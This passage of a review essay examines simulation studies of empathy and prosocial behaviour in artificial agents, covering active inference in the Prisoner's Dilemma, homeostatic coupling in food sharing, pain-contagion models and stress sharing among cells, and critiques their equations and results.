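Cooperation fell at λ = 0.3 and above, rose at 0.1 and barely changed at 0.2, where an agent that expects defection is indifferent between the two moves. If planning had made agents more alert to the rewards of defecting, it should have reduced cooperation at 0.2 too. The pattern looks more like agents choosing more randomly, which moves the probability of each choice closer to 50%.

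The scoring rule has exactly this effect. The planner in the February version averaged the score over the horizon:

G(π) = (1/H) Σ [(1 − λ)G_self + λG_other + G_epistemic]

Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of 0.5 and doesn't affect later rounds. With a one-round horizon, plans that begin with cooperation score better by 0.5. With a three-round horizon, they score better by only 0.17, because the formula divides the score by three. If the precision stays at 4, the agent's probability of cooperating drops from 0.88 to 0.66, even though the game and the agent's values haven't changed. Dividing the score by three has the same effect as dividing the precision by three.

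The division alone would have reduced mutual cooperation at λ = 0.3 to about 0.44, but the simulated rate was 0.60, so other parts of the planning process must have offset some of the loss. To isolate the effect of foresight, a researcher would have to add up the scores without dividing, or raise the precision in proportion to the horizon.

In the August revision, the effect of planning depends on the partner. When the agent's model predicted little reciprocity from its partner, planning slightly reduced cooperation near the crossover. It did not measurably change the weight that pairs needed to cooperate more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the February version had reported a rise from 0.35 to 0.45. Against tit-for-tat, planning strongly increased cooperation in 60-round games with λ = 0.3, again with ten seeds.

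A two-round example shows the reason. Suppose a tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate, and the agent has λ = 0.3. If the agent looks only one round ahead, it defects, because it values defecting at 3.5 and mutual cooperation at 3. Over two rounds, the partner's reply also counts:

| Agent's two moves | Agent's payoffs | Partner's payoffs | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 | 6.0 |
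| Cooperate, defect | 3 + 5 | 3 + 0 | 6.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 + 0 | 0 + 5 | 5.0 |
| Defect, defect | 5 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 4.5 |

Both of the better plans start with cooperation. If the agent makes a new two-round plan after every move, it keeps cooperating and never reaches the defection at the end of its preferred plan.

A completely selfish agent would do the same, since cooperating and then defecting earns it 8 points and defecting twice earns it 6. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that patient self-interest may partly substitute for λ in their model. Cooperation with a player who reciprocates is therefore weak evidence of concern. A better test is whether an agent still helps in the last round, or helps a partner who can never repay it.

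### A weighted sum of payoffs

In this game, G_self amounts to the agent's expected payoff with a minus sign, and G_other to the partner's:

G_other(a) = −Σ q(b) u_partner(a, b)

Here a is the agent's move, b is a possible move by the partner, q(b) is the predicted probability of b, and u_partner is the partner's payoff. Minimising the weighted sum of the two G terms is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the two payoffs. The agents have preference vectors, as active inference agents normally do, but these do not determine their choices. In the paper's threshold analysis, the probability of cooperating depends only on the precision and the difference in weighted payoffs. This is why payoffs alone were enough to reproduce the February cooperation rates.

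Using the full formula for expected free energy would have made little difference here, because it would favour the same moves as the payoffs. If a modeller turned the payoffs into a preference prior, the expected value of an outcome would be its payoff plus a constant. Risk also includes the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Because the agent knows its own move, this entropy comes entirely from uncertainty about its partner's move. If the agent's move does not affect its partner's, the entropy is the same for cooperating and defecting, so it cancels. Ambiguity is zero because both players see the result.

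The information bonus is the remaining difference from an ordinary weighted sum. It is not part of G_other, and λ does not multiply it, so a selfish agent is as curious about its partner as an empathic agent is.

Economists were using sums of this kind decades earlier. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, assumed that a player values a combination of their own income and their opponent's, with a weight that varies from person to person. Levine estimated how altruism and spite are distributed among people from their choices in experiments such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. Albarracin and colleagues do not allow λ to be negative, so an agent in their model can be indifferent to its partner but cannot wish it harm. They also set λ by hand rather than estimating it from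 people's behaviour.

The game leaves other parts of empathy untested. Its rules specify the partner's payoffs, so the agent cannot misjudge what its partner wants. Albarracin and colleagues recognise that the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot test perspective-taking when one player knows something the other does not, and they propose tasks in which the players must communicate. They would also like to try agents that gather resources on a grid and choose their partners, so that defecting is a pattern of behaviour instead of a single labelled move.

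For larger groups, they suggest dividing λ equally among the other N − 1 agents:

G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + (λ / (N − 1)) Σ G_other

With λ = 0.5 and eleven agents, each agent would give itself a weight of 0.5 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.05. To be worth choosing, an act that helped just one other agent would have to reduce that agent's expected free energy by more than ten times the amount it added to the actor's own.

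### Concern that depends on the partner

Albarracin and colleagues regard the fixed λ as a central limitation. The agent infers its partner's λ but uses that estimate only to predict moves, and they propose letting it also influence the agent's own λ. An agent could then care less about a partner who keeps exploiting it and more about one who reciprocates. They do not implement this in the paper, but they report working on a version in which λ depends on the agent's own resources.

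The weight λ would have to fall a long way to reduce cooperation much. An agent that halved its λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would still cooperate 88 per cent of the time with an opponent that was certain to defect. At 0.2 it would cooperate half the time, and the rate would drop to about 2 per cent only if λ were close to zero.

The partner's concern for the agent can also be hard to infer. Suppose an agent usually cooperates, and its partner expects this but defects. A selfish partner would defect almost every time, but a partner with λ = 0.3 would also defect 88 per cent of the time, so the defection is weak evidence of selfishness. If the agent reacted by lowering its own λ, two moderately empathic agents might stop cooperating. What the partner does when it expects the agent to defect is much better evidence, since a partner with λ = 0.3 would then cooperate 88 per cent of the time and a selfish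 one only 2 per cent.

The paper also suggests regulating empathy through precision, so that an agent relies more on its partner model when that model predicts well. Albarracin and colleagues warn that this would not make the agent kinder, because it could use good predictions either to cooperate or to exploit. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, built an agent that illustrates the problem. It plays an investment game with four partners and keeps a separate level of confidence for each. Its confidence rises when it gave the partner's actual response a probability above one half and falls when that probability was below one half. With higher confidence, it more strongly favors the investments it rates highest for that partner.

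In their simulations, this confidence was strongly associated with how predictable a partner was (a partial correlation of −0.66 with surprise) but hardly at all with how much the agent earned (0.09). A partner who always cheats is perfectly predictable, so if λ followed the same signal, the agent would come to care most about the partners who cooperate or cheat most reliably. Confidence also lagged behind events, and the confidence an agent had built up with a trustworthy partner continued to affect its choices after that partner began to cheat.

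Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, have a working agent with conditional concern, though it does not use active inference. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" values an outcome at

U_i = R_i + Σ R_j × B_ij

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is another player's, and B_ij is its belief that the other player values people in the same way that it does. A belief of 1 counts the other player equally with itself, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. A belief of zero makes it selfish towards that player.

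In one example, a player can give up 1 to give someone else 3. The Reciprocator starts with a belief of 0.5, so it values the gift at 1.5 and makes it. If the other player then refuses without provocation, the belief drops below 0.05 at the 2.5 per cent error rate used in much of the study, and the Reciprocator stops giving. If the other player refuses after the Reciprocator has refused first, the belief falls much less, since another Reciprocator might have done the same. The Reciprocator distinguishes the two cases by working out what the other player could have believed about it at the time.

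Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let such agents compete over many generations in populations of ten, where successful types became more common. The Reciprocator became the most common type against selfish players and unconditional altruists once each pair interacted at least three times. In games of nine rounds, it withstood error rates of almost 30 per cent. It also beat established strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, including tit-for-tat, at nearly every setting the researchers tried. These results support the idea that conditional concern can survive among players who would exploit an agent with a fixed λ of 0.6.

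The Reciprocator does not help everyone who helps it. An unconditional altruist values people differently, so once the Reciprocator has identified one, its belief that it is playing another Reciprocator falls towards zero and it stops helping. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". It takes longer to recognise an altruist than a selfish player, because altruists and Reciprocators both begin by cooperating. Until then, it helps the altruist as much as it would another Reciprocator.

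## Linking one agent's bodily needs to another's

An animal dies if it cannot keep its energy and temperature within limits, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can earn nothing in every round and start the next no worse off. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) traces empathy and emotional contagion to the brain system that anticipates such bodily needs. Several researchers have simulated a simple version of this idea. Each agent tries to reduce a homeostatic drive, which measures how far its bodily state is from the state it must keep. A partner's need adds to that drive, so the agent has a reason to feed a hungry partner.

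### Sharing food

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses the simplest task of this kind. The idea came from experiments by Frans de Waal in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one could reach it. In the simulation, one agent has food, and its partner has none and cannot act. At each step, the agent either eats or passes food to its partner. Each is either fed or hungry. Without food, a fed agent becomes hungry with probability 0.1 at each step, and a hungry one stays hungry. The episode ends if either is hungry for ten steps in a row.

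The agent's drive in a bodily state s is

D = −ln P*(s)

where P* is 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. The drive is therefore 0.05 nats for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. P* works like a preference prior, and the drive is surprise under preferred states: how improbable the agent's condition would be if it were always as likely to be fed as it prefers.

The agents nevertheless use reinforcement learning, not active inference. They learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, defined as the fall in drive from one step to the next. They do not calculate expected free energy, which can lead to different choices. If a fed agent passes its food, its expected drive rises from 0.05 to 0.35 nats because it may become hungry, so a selfish reinforcement learner eats. A selfish active inference agent with the same preferences would compare risk, which is 0.05 nats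 for eating and 0.02 for passing. It would slightly favour passing, even though neither calculation includes the partner, just as the agent in the warm room preferred a heater that sometimes fails. If the preferred probability of being fed were 0.99, the risks would be 0.01 and 0.14 nats, and the agent would eat.

To link the two agents, Yoshida and Man add the partner's drive to the agent's own:

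D = D_self + wD_partner

They set the weight w to 0.5. Suppose that the agent is fed, its partner is hungry, and the agent looks one step ahead. Passing the food gives it a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, but it ends the partner's hunger for certain. Hunger adds the same amount to either agent's drive, so passing pays once w exceeds 0.1. The same reasoning covers the other cases:

| Agent | Partner | Added chance that the agent is hungry | Reduced chance that the partner is hungry | Passing pays if |
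|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | 0.1 | 1 | w > 0.1 |
| Fed | Fed | 0.1 | 0.1 | w > 1 |
| Hungry | Hungry | 1 | 1 | w > 1 |
| Hungry | Fed | 1 | 0.1 | w > 10 |

At w = 0.5, an agent that looks one step ahead shares only when it is fed and its partner is hungry.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, training 20 agents in each:

| Condition | Agent observes partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the agent learned |
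|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, when the partner is hungry |

Only the affective and full conditions produced long episodes. Observing the partner's hunger did not by itself lead to sharing, just as predicting a partner's moves did not lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish agent also had no reason of its own to prolong the episode, because it earns reward only when its drive falls, and eating when already fed earns it nothing more.

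The affective agents could not see when their partner was hungry, so they gave it more food than it needed. This is a sensible precaution under the one-step calculation, which implies that at w = 0.5 a fed agent should pass food whenever it puts the chance that its partner is hungry above 11 per cent. After passing food once, it would eat twice and then pass again. The full agents could wait until their partner showed signs of hunger.

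### Fetching and carrying

Helping takes more work in two further tasks. In the first, the agent moves along a row of five positions, with food at one end and its partner confined to the other. To feed its partner, it has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over, and it can eat the food at any point on the way. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of zero. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so overeating also increases it. The episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1.

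In the other task, both agents move freely in a two-dimensional field, and either can feed the other when they are close together. An agent cannot move once its energy falls below −0.7. At each step, each agent also has a 0.0005 probability of an accident that leaves it stranded at that energy level. A stranded agent has about 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the episode ends.

As in the food-sharing task, coupled agents learned to help, while agents in the none and cognitive conditions did not, and their episodes stayed short. On the row of five positions, the partner's drive varied widely in the affective condition, probably because the agent fed it without knowing how hungry it was. In an example from the field, one agent collected food and brought it back to a stranded partner, which could then move again.

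The uncoupled agents could in principle have come to help each other in the field out of self-interest, since a rescuer may later need rescuing, but they did not. The task gave reciprocity little chance to develop, though, because accidents are rare and an agent can't refuse help to a particular partner unless it recognises that partner and remembers how it behaved.

### Reading need from an expression

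In the coupled conditions so far, the agent received its partner's true energy state from the simulation. Yoshida and Man then let the agent observe only an outward expression of that state, as an animal sees only another's face or posture. A fixed neural network converts the partner's bodily state into this expression, which is a list of five numbers. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same network, assuming that members of a species express hunger in similar ways.

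The agent has access to both its own energy and its own expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to infer energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression and uses the inferred energy to calculate the partner's drive.

The cognitive and full conditions each had two versions, in which the agent observed either the raw expression or the state that the decoder inferred from it. As a control, Yoshida and Man also tested an untrained decoder with random connections. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived on the row of five positions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from 20 runs.

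| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded state | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded state | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the cognitive agents were in effect letting their partners starve. Reading the partner's hunger accurately did not change this.

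Unexpectedly, coupled agents with an untrained decoder kept their partners alive for more than a thousand steps on average, even though the decoder's readings were meaningless. This did not happen in the food-sharing task, and Yoshida and Man suspect that the continuous energy scale contributed to the result. Even a random decoder may give a reading that changes when the partner eats, and in some runs feeding the partner may have happened to move that reading in the right direction. The wide confidence intervals fit this explanation, although nobody has tested it.

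The trained decoder depends on the two bodies being alike. If the partner's expression of hunger resembled the agent's own expression of fullness, the agent would conclude that the partner had eaten enough. The agent that projected its own temperature preference onto its housemate made the same kind of mistake.

### What the coupling changes

Yoshida and Man describe the partner's distress as affecting the agent's own well-being. In their equations, however, the partner's hunger only adds a term to the agent's drive, without using up the agent's energy or making it hungry. The agent makes the same choices as one that minimises a weighted sum of two scores, with a w of 0.5 corresponding to an other-regarding weight λ of one third. The "affective" condition is therefore hard to distinguish from empathic concern. The advantage of coupling over observation follows from the design, since only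 the coupled agents gain anything by helping.

An earlier workshop paper by Yoshida and Man (2024), *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, concludes that helping requires some motivation beyond each individual's own homeostasis, and the researchers have to add that motivation. The need to maintain one's own body did not produce concern for anyone else's. This result is relevant to the argument that embodiment leads to care, which *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) supports by citing the coupling experiments.

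*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, by Aishik Sanyal, links the partner's needs more directly to the agent's own bodily state. The partner's distress changes the agent's running estimate of its own energy, along with simple stand-ins for mood and arousal, and the planner scores only these internal quantities. Sanyal argues that this is not equivalent to giving the agent a bonus for helping. To show that the coupling caused the helping, Sanyal cut it in one test and fed the agent a false signal of the partner's energy in another. Both changes eliminated helping, while a sham change that left the signal intact did not.

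These tests show how the partner's distress affects the program's calculations, but not that the agent chooses differently from one that gives its partner's welfare a suitable weight. A further test could distinguish the two by checking whether a hungry partner makes the agent misjudge its own energy. The coupling would predict this error because it affects the agent's energy estimate, which a separate welfare term would not.

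Sanyal's agent also needed much stronger coupling to switch from eating to sharing, about 0.91 compared with the one-step threshold of 0.1 in Yoshida and Man's task. The two tasks differ in how much the agent loses by sharing. Sanyal's agent started with an energy of 0.55 and needed the food too. Sharing left it with 0.54 instead of 0.79 and left the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19, so the agent lost as much as the partner gained.

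In a longer task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. When energy costs were low, the agent rescued its partner at every coupling strength from 0.25 upwards. When energy costs were medium or high, it failed to do so within the 18 steps available at any strength up to 1.

### Pain as a prediction error

Yoshida and Man wrote down by hand which bodily states are good. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, tried to derive pain from free energy instead. Their agent predicts what it will see, what it will sense of its own body, and how its actions will move it:

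F = ½[s_v − g_v(φ)]² + ½[s_p − g_p(φ)]² + ½[φ − g(φ′, a′)]²

Here φ is the agent's estimate of its bodily state, s_v and s_p are what it sees and what it senses of its body, and each g is a prediction. The last term compares φ with the state expected from the previous state φ′ and action a′. Damage makes these predictions fail. The researchers treat any free energy above zero as pain.

The simulation by Feng and colleagues uses only the last term. An agent in a grid world that hits a dangerous object loses control of its movements, so a command to go right may take it left. When it ends up in a square it did not expect, it is in pain. Feng and colleagues reduce the free energy to two values, pain or no pain.

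This pain is variational free energy, which does not depend on preferences. The agent keeps its original rule for how its actions move it. If it could learn that the action "right" now moved it left, its predictions would be accurate again and the pain would stop, although the damage would remain. A warning signal that fades as an animal gets used to its injury may be useful, but it would be a poor guide to whether a companion still needs help.

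The model then has to turn pain in another agent into pain in the observer. Feng and colleagues use a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses, as brain cells do. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent is injured, and its pain neurons fire.
2. They trigger motor neurons that turn the agent red, a stand-in for a cry or a grimace.
3. The agent sees its own colour 200 milliseconds later, while the motor neurons are still firing.
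4. The network strengthens the connections between the neurons that see red and the motor neurons that produce it.

After 100 rounds, seeing another red agent activates some of the motor neurons that fire when the agent itself turns red, and these activate its pain neurons. These motor neurons are the model's version of mirror neurons. Other neurons fire when the agent turns red but not when it sees another agent do so. They let it distinguish its own pain from another agent's and keep it from turning red in response.

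In the rescue task, the trained agent (the observer) is in a safe area and its companion is in a dangerous one. The companion hits the object and turns red, which causes the observer pain. A switch in the safe area opens a passage between the two areas. The observer eventually touches the switch by accident, the companion escapes and recovers, and the observer's pain ends. The observer treats this relief as a reward and uses reinforcement learning to find the quickest path to the switch. The set-up follows an experiment by Bartal and colleagues (2011) in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

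Free energy therefore explains when the agents are in pain, but it does not determine what they do. The model also explicitly makes an agent's own relief its motive for helping. Feng and colleagues write that an agent that helps its companion will "indirectly help itself".

### Bodily stakes without a partner

An agent can represent a bodily need without acting on it, even when the need is its own. Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, shows this with a single agent that has a body to look after. The agent lives on a 15-by-15 grid. Its bodily condition tends to improve near the top and deteriorate near the bottom, while its observations become clearer towards the right. It receives no reward. Part of its network learns how repeating each action for several steps would change its bodily condition.

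These predictions do not directly control the agent's movements. Pae adds a separate link, called conation, which trains the agent to favour actions it predicts will be good for its body. Agents with the link spent a median of 69 per cent of their time in the top-right zone, which was the best of nine equal zones for both body and observation. Without the link, that figure fell to 38 per cent, and time in the bottom zones rose from 2 to 15 per cent. These agents had still learned the bodily effects of their actions accurately.

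In a second comparison, Pae worsened the agent's bodily condition for 20 steps. This caused a lasting change in a slowly changing internal state that affects how the agent processes its observations. The change was much smaller when Pae cut the route from the body to that state. In this design, the part that lets a bodily shock alter perception is separate from the part that disposes the agent to act on it. This separation is relevant to affective empathy because a partner's distress could alter an agent's state without making the agent more likely to help. Pae's experiments contain no partner and do not address concern for others.

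In *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model*, Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026) use active inference to model two agents. Each regulates its energy and temperature by cooling down, warming up, eating, playing or sleeping. Both prefer a moderate level of energy, but one prefers to be hot and the other cold. They take turns proposing symbols, which come to stand for actions. The listener is more likely to accept a symbol that fits its own aims. When the listener rejects a symbol, the proposer shifts its own preferences towards the bodily state it would expect from the listener's symbol and away from the state it would expect from its own symbol.

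Neither agent had access to the other's preferences or bodily state. Over time, the two agents' preferences converged on an intermediate temperature. They then needed to warm up and cool down less often, which saved energy. Some symbols that had meant "eat" came to mean "sleep".

This compromise concerns what the agents want. It leaves out the situation that affective empathy is supposed to deal with, in which one agent has a need that the other could relieve. Adjusting preferences also has limited use for bodily needs, because a starving animal that came to prefer an empty stomach would still starve.

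Concern could also depend on the agent's own bodily state. Albarracin and colleagues are working on a version of λ that depends on the agent's resources, but they do not appear to have published results from it. In the food-sharing task, helping already depends on the agent's resources even when the weight is fixed, because food is worth more to a hungry agent. At w = 0.5, a hungry agent feeds itself first. A variable weight would matter for an agent with w above 1, which would otherwise give its only meal to an equally hungry partner.

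In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a rule would eventually protect an empathic agent from a player that always defects, since the agent would stop cooperating as its resources ran low. The protection would be crude, because the agent would still let others exploit it while it had plenty, and once it ran low it would withdraw from good partners as readily as from bad ones.

### Relief and concern

An agent that suffers when its partner suffers can feel better by ending the partner's suffering or by ending its own exposure to it. For example, a person who passes someone begging in the cold may give them money or cross the street. If the person only wants to stop feeling bad, the easier option is better.

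We can add such an option to the food-sharing task. Suppose the agent is fed, its partner is hungry, w is 0.5, and the agent can look away for one step, which removes the partner's contribution to the agent's drive.

| Choice | Agent's own drive | Added by the partner | Total | Partner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat and watch | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.55 | Hungry |
| Pass the food | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.37 | Fed |
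| Eat and look away | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Hungry |

The agent looks away unless the penalty for doing so exceeds 0.32 nats. It would still look away if it felt its partner's hunger ten times as strongly, because a larger coupling strength w makes watching a hungry partner worse but doesn't change the score for looking away.

When scoring these choices, an agent with empathic concern would count the hunger it expects its partner to have, even if it won't see that hunger. Looking away would then score 1.55, the same as eating and watching, and the agent would pass the food. If neither agent can look away, the two behave identically.

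None of these simulations lets the agent relieve its own distress by escaping instead of helping. In the rescue task, the observer can end its pain only by touching the switch. If it could turn away, it would no longer see red, and the pain would also stop. Yoshida and Man's formula is a less clear case, because it contains the partner's actual drive, which the agent cannot reduce by leaving. In the two-dimensional field, an agent can walk away from a stranded partner, but the partner's hunger counts just as much at any distance. Read literally, the formula describes an agent that cares about its partner's condition, although the researchers motivate it with the personal distress that people feel at the sight of suffering. The version with the decoder is closer to personal distress, because its drive depends on an expression that the agent has to perceive. An agent that could avoid seeing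 the expression could reduce the drive by doing so.

An agent that was rewarded for relieving its partner's distress, but not penalized when the distress began, could gain by hurting its partner and then rescuing it. Yoshida and Man's rule prevents this by making the reward the change in drive. The agent loses as much when its partner becomes hungry as it gains from feeding the partner, and the loss comes first.

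Distress at another's need often accompanies concern for them, and a parent who can't bear a baby's crying need not be selfish. But a parent who wanted only relief would be as content with earplugs as with feeding the baby, and most parents would refuse earplugs if the baby was still hungry. In a simulation, the equivalent would be letting an agent switch off the coupling permanently. An agent that wants to minimise its felt distress would do so, but one that counts its partner's future hunger would decline because it could foresee that it would stop feeding the partner afterwards.

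Albarracin and colleagues recognise a related gap in their own model. They note that psychologists increasingly think people regulate their empathy according to their goals and how much it demands of them. An agent that could adjust its λ to protect itself from exploitation could also withdraw from a partner whose needs are merely hard to meet. They suggest giving agents something like a social urge, such as a need for affiliation, that can be satisfied only if their partners do well. This would give an agent a reason to stay with a partner, but an agent with a general need for company might still leave a sick companion for a healthy one.

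An agent that leaves its partner may still be concerned about it. When energy use was high in Sanyal's corridor, the agent could not save its partner at any coupling strength tested, and the coupling caused it distress that it could not relieve by helping. Looking away would have spared the agent this distress without harming the partner. A fair test of concern has to offer both effective help and an easier escape, and the agent has to know that its partner will stay hungry if it leaves.

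## Enlarging the self to include others

In the food-sharing task, the hungry partner mattered to the agent because the researchers had added the partner's drive to the agent's own. Other researchers think concern for others can arise without this addition, because an agent can keep looking after itself while what counts as "itself" grows to include others.

### Cells that share stress

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) defines stress as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. The paper compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goals an agent can pursue. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar around it for a short time. A dog's is larger but probably doesn't include events 100 miles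 away in two months' time. A person can work towards goals beyond their own death. The cone grows when an agent begins to treat others' stress as something to reduce.

Doctor and colleagues' clearest example is the gap junction, a channel that lets molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. When an injury causes calcium to surge in one cell, the surge can spread to its neighbours. Nothing about the calcium shows where it came from, so the neighbours react as if they had been injured themselves. The paper says such cells cooperate "not because the agents have become less selfish" but because the self has grown. It explains cancer as the result of cells losing these connections, after which they can go back to behaving like single-celled organisms and treating the rest of the body as their surroundings.

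Doctor and colleagues argue this in words and diagrams, without equations or simulations. Levin, a co-author, later helped simulate the idea in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024). In the simulation, the scrambled cells of a grid have to rearrange themselves into a smiling face. A cell is stressed if it is in the wrong place. It moves by swapping places with other cells, but it can't displace a cell that is already in the right place, so it often gets stuck. With stress sharing, a stuck cell passes its stress to its immediate neighbors, and they open a passage. Over many generations of selection and mutation, populations that shared stress reached the target pattern faster.

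Shreesha and Levin call this cooperation "without built-in altruism", because each cell only tries to reduce its own stress. In the program, however, a rule makes a settled cell open a passage when it receives stress, without weighing up other ways to relieve it. The cell also keeps its correct place. The simulation shows that sharing stress can help a group reach a target, but no cell has to give up anything for another. The researchers also chose the common target. A related simulation, *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, builds in the shared goal even more explicitly by making each cell's reward depend on how well the whole collective is doing.

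*Engineering Compassion*, a blog post about these ideas, describes stress as prediction error. This is comparable to variational free energy only if the "predictions" are goals, since variational free energy does not depend on what an agent wants. Stress in this sense is closer to homeostatic drive.

### A vow to help everyone

In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who vows to attain awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues argue that the vow immediately makes a person's care infinite, because it covers every being at every time. They draw one cone for the states an agent cares about and another for the states it can physically reach, and the vow makes only the first infinite.

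This is in tension with Doctor and colleagues' suggestion that an agent cares about what it actively spends energy trying to achieve. Someone may take the vow without immediately changing what they do. Doctor and colleagues accept that a new bodhisattva's life will go on much as before, so the infinite cone at first describes a commitment rather than a change in behaviour.

The size of an agent's cone of concern can't show whether it cares about others or wants to harm them. In the chess example in "Biology, Buddhism, and AI", the states a player "cares" about are positions on the board. "Biology, Buddhism, and AI" also considers Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants to keep every being from awakening. Māra's goal covers all beings at all times and isn't selfish in the usual sense. The paper argues that Māra only wants to preserve the status quo, which takes less knowledge and intervention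 than helping everyone to change. But if bodhisattvas were awakening people, Māra would have to keep track of every bodhisattva and undo their work. Even if the paper's argument were right, it would rank Māra lower for having an easier task, not for being cruel.

### Whether a larger self is still selfish

If one person helps another only because the other has become part of them, the helper seems to be helping themselves. The passage about gap junctions comes close to this view, since it describes the cells as no less selfish than before.

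Buddhism offers a different answer, in which the boundary of the self stops determining whose suffering matters, rather than expanding to include other people. Doctor and colleagues describe the self as a model that an agent constructs with the same machinery it uses to model others. If there is no enduring self behind the model, an agent has no special reason to put its own suffering first.

An agent could minimise the total stress of everyone concerned, weighting each person equally, either because its self includes them or because it cares about them for their own sake. These accounts differ when something good for one individual is bad for the whole. If a close friend is offered the job they have always wanted on another continent, a self that includes the friend would lose one of its parts when they left, while someone who cares about the friend for the friend's own sake has a reason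 to help them go.

It also matters whose preferences the larger self uses. People decide what is good for their own arm based on their own preferences. An agent that treated its housemate's body the same way would again assume that a housemate who likes the cold shares its taste for warmth.

Defenders could reply that "self" here just means everyone whose good counts for the agent, each by their own standards. An agent with such a self is selfish only in the trivial sense that it acts on its own motives. The reply works, but "the self has grown" then means that the agent cares about more beings, and no longer explains why it does.

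### Compassion as a winning strategy

In *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity*, Ho, Nakamura and Swain (2023) openly appeal to self-interest, arguing that compassion consistently produces the best results "even if assessed for one's own sake only". They combine the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, active inference between two people, and Mahayana Buddhism, and propose four hypotheses, but present no simulations or new data.

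The game theory is the most formal part. They write G for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and U for cooperating alone. They require

G > R > P > U and 2R > G + U

The second condition means that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other. In their example, the payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 represent years in prison, so each player serves one year per round if both always cooperate and an average of one and a half if they take turns. Two tit-for-tat players can start taking turns in this way after a single mistake, which is why Ho and colleagues recommend tit-for-tat with occasional forgiveness.

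They think people in conflict miss this because they see every gain for the other side as a loss for their own. One of their hypotheses is that such people mistakenly treat the payoff as a linear function of the two players' moves, when it really depends on how the moves interact. But in their own example the payoff is linear. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, then

payoff = −2 − own move + 2 × other's move

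gives all four results. There is room for both players to gain because cooperating costs one year and saves the other player two. Ho and colleagues write the true payoff as one player's move "times" the other's, which can only be a loose way of saying that both matter. A literal product would always give the two players the same payoff, and nobody could exploit anyone.

In the active inference part, Ho and colleagues call two people strongly coupled when each one's actions provide nearly everything the other senses. They claim that the separation between self and other then breaks down. They present this with diagrams and approximations, but do not specify a generative model that would imply it. Strong influence does not by itself remove a Markov blanket. Two people in contact only by telephone may completely change each other's minds, but everything they learn about each other still passes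 along the line.

Ho and colleagues also claim that the pair minimises free energy collectively if and only if one person's surprise falls without increasing the other's. This isn't true of their total free energy, which falls by 2 nats if Alice's falls by 3 and Bob's rises by 1. Their condition is a stricter and more considerate standard, because it doesn't allow one person to gain by making the other worse off.

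Ho and colleagues draw the idea of a larger self from Buddhist practice. They describe compassion as a gradual widening of "identification", by which they mean treating someone's conditions as one's own. It begins with family and extends to friends, strangers and enemies until it covers all beings equally. They recommend *lojong*, a form of mental training whose exercises include imagining taking on others' suffering and giving away one's own happiness.

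Identification and the winning strategy lead to different choices in the last round of a game. A self-interested player may defect there because the other can no longer retaliate. Ho and colleagues recognise this, and say that a practitioner must think of relationships as continuing beyond this lifetime. But for someone who identifies with the other player as much as with themselves, accepting one more year in prison to spare the other player two is worthwhile in any round, including the last.

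Retaliation raises a similar difficulty. Ho and colleagues say that a player should usually answer defection with defection, though without resentment and not necessarily with violence. They give Gandhi's campaign of non-cooperation as an example. For a player who weighs both sides equally, retaliating makes the present round worse, so it makes sense only if it leads to enough cooperation later.

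### Mortal agents that keep their options open

Leonardo Christov-Moore, Arthur Juliani and colleagues also begin from self-interest in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They propose that an agent with a vulnerable body could come to care for others because of what it needs to stay alive. Their argument runs as follows:

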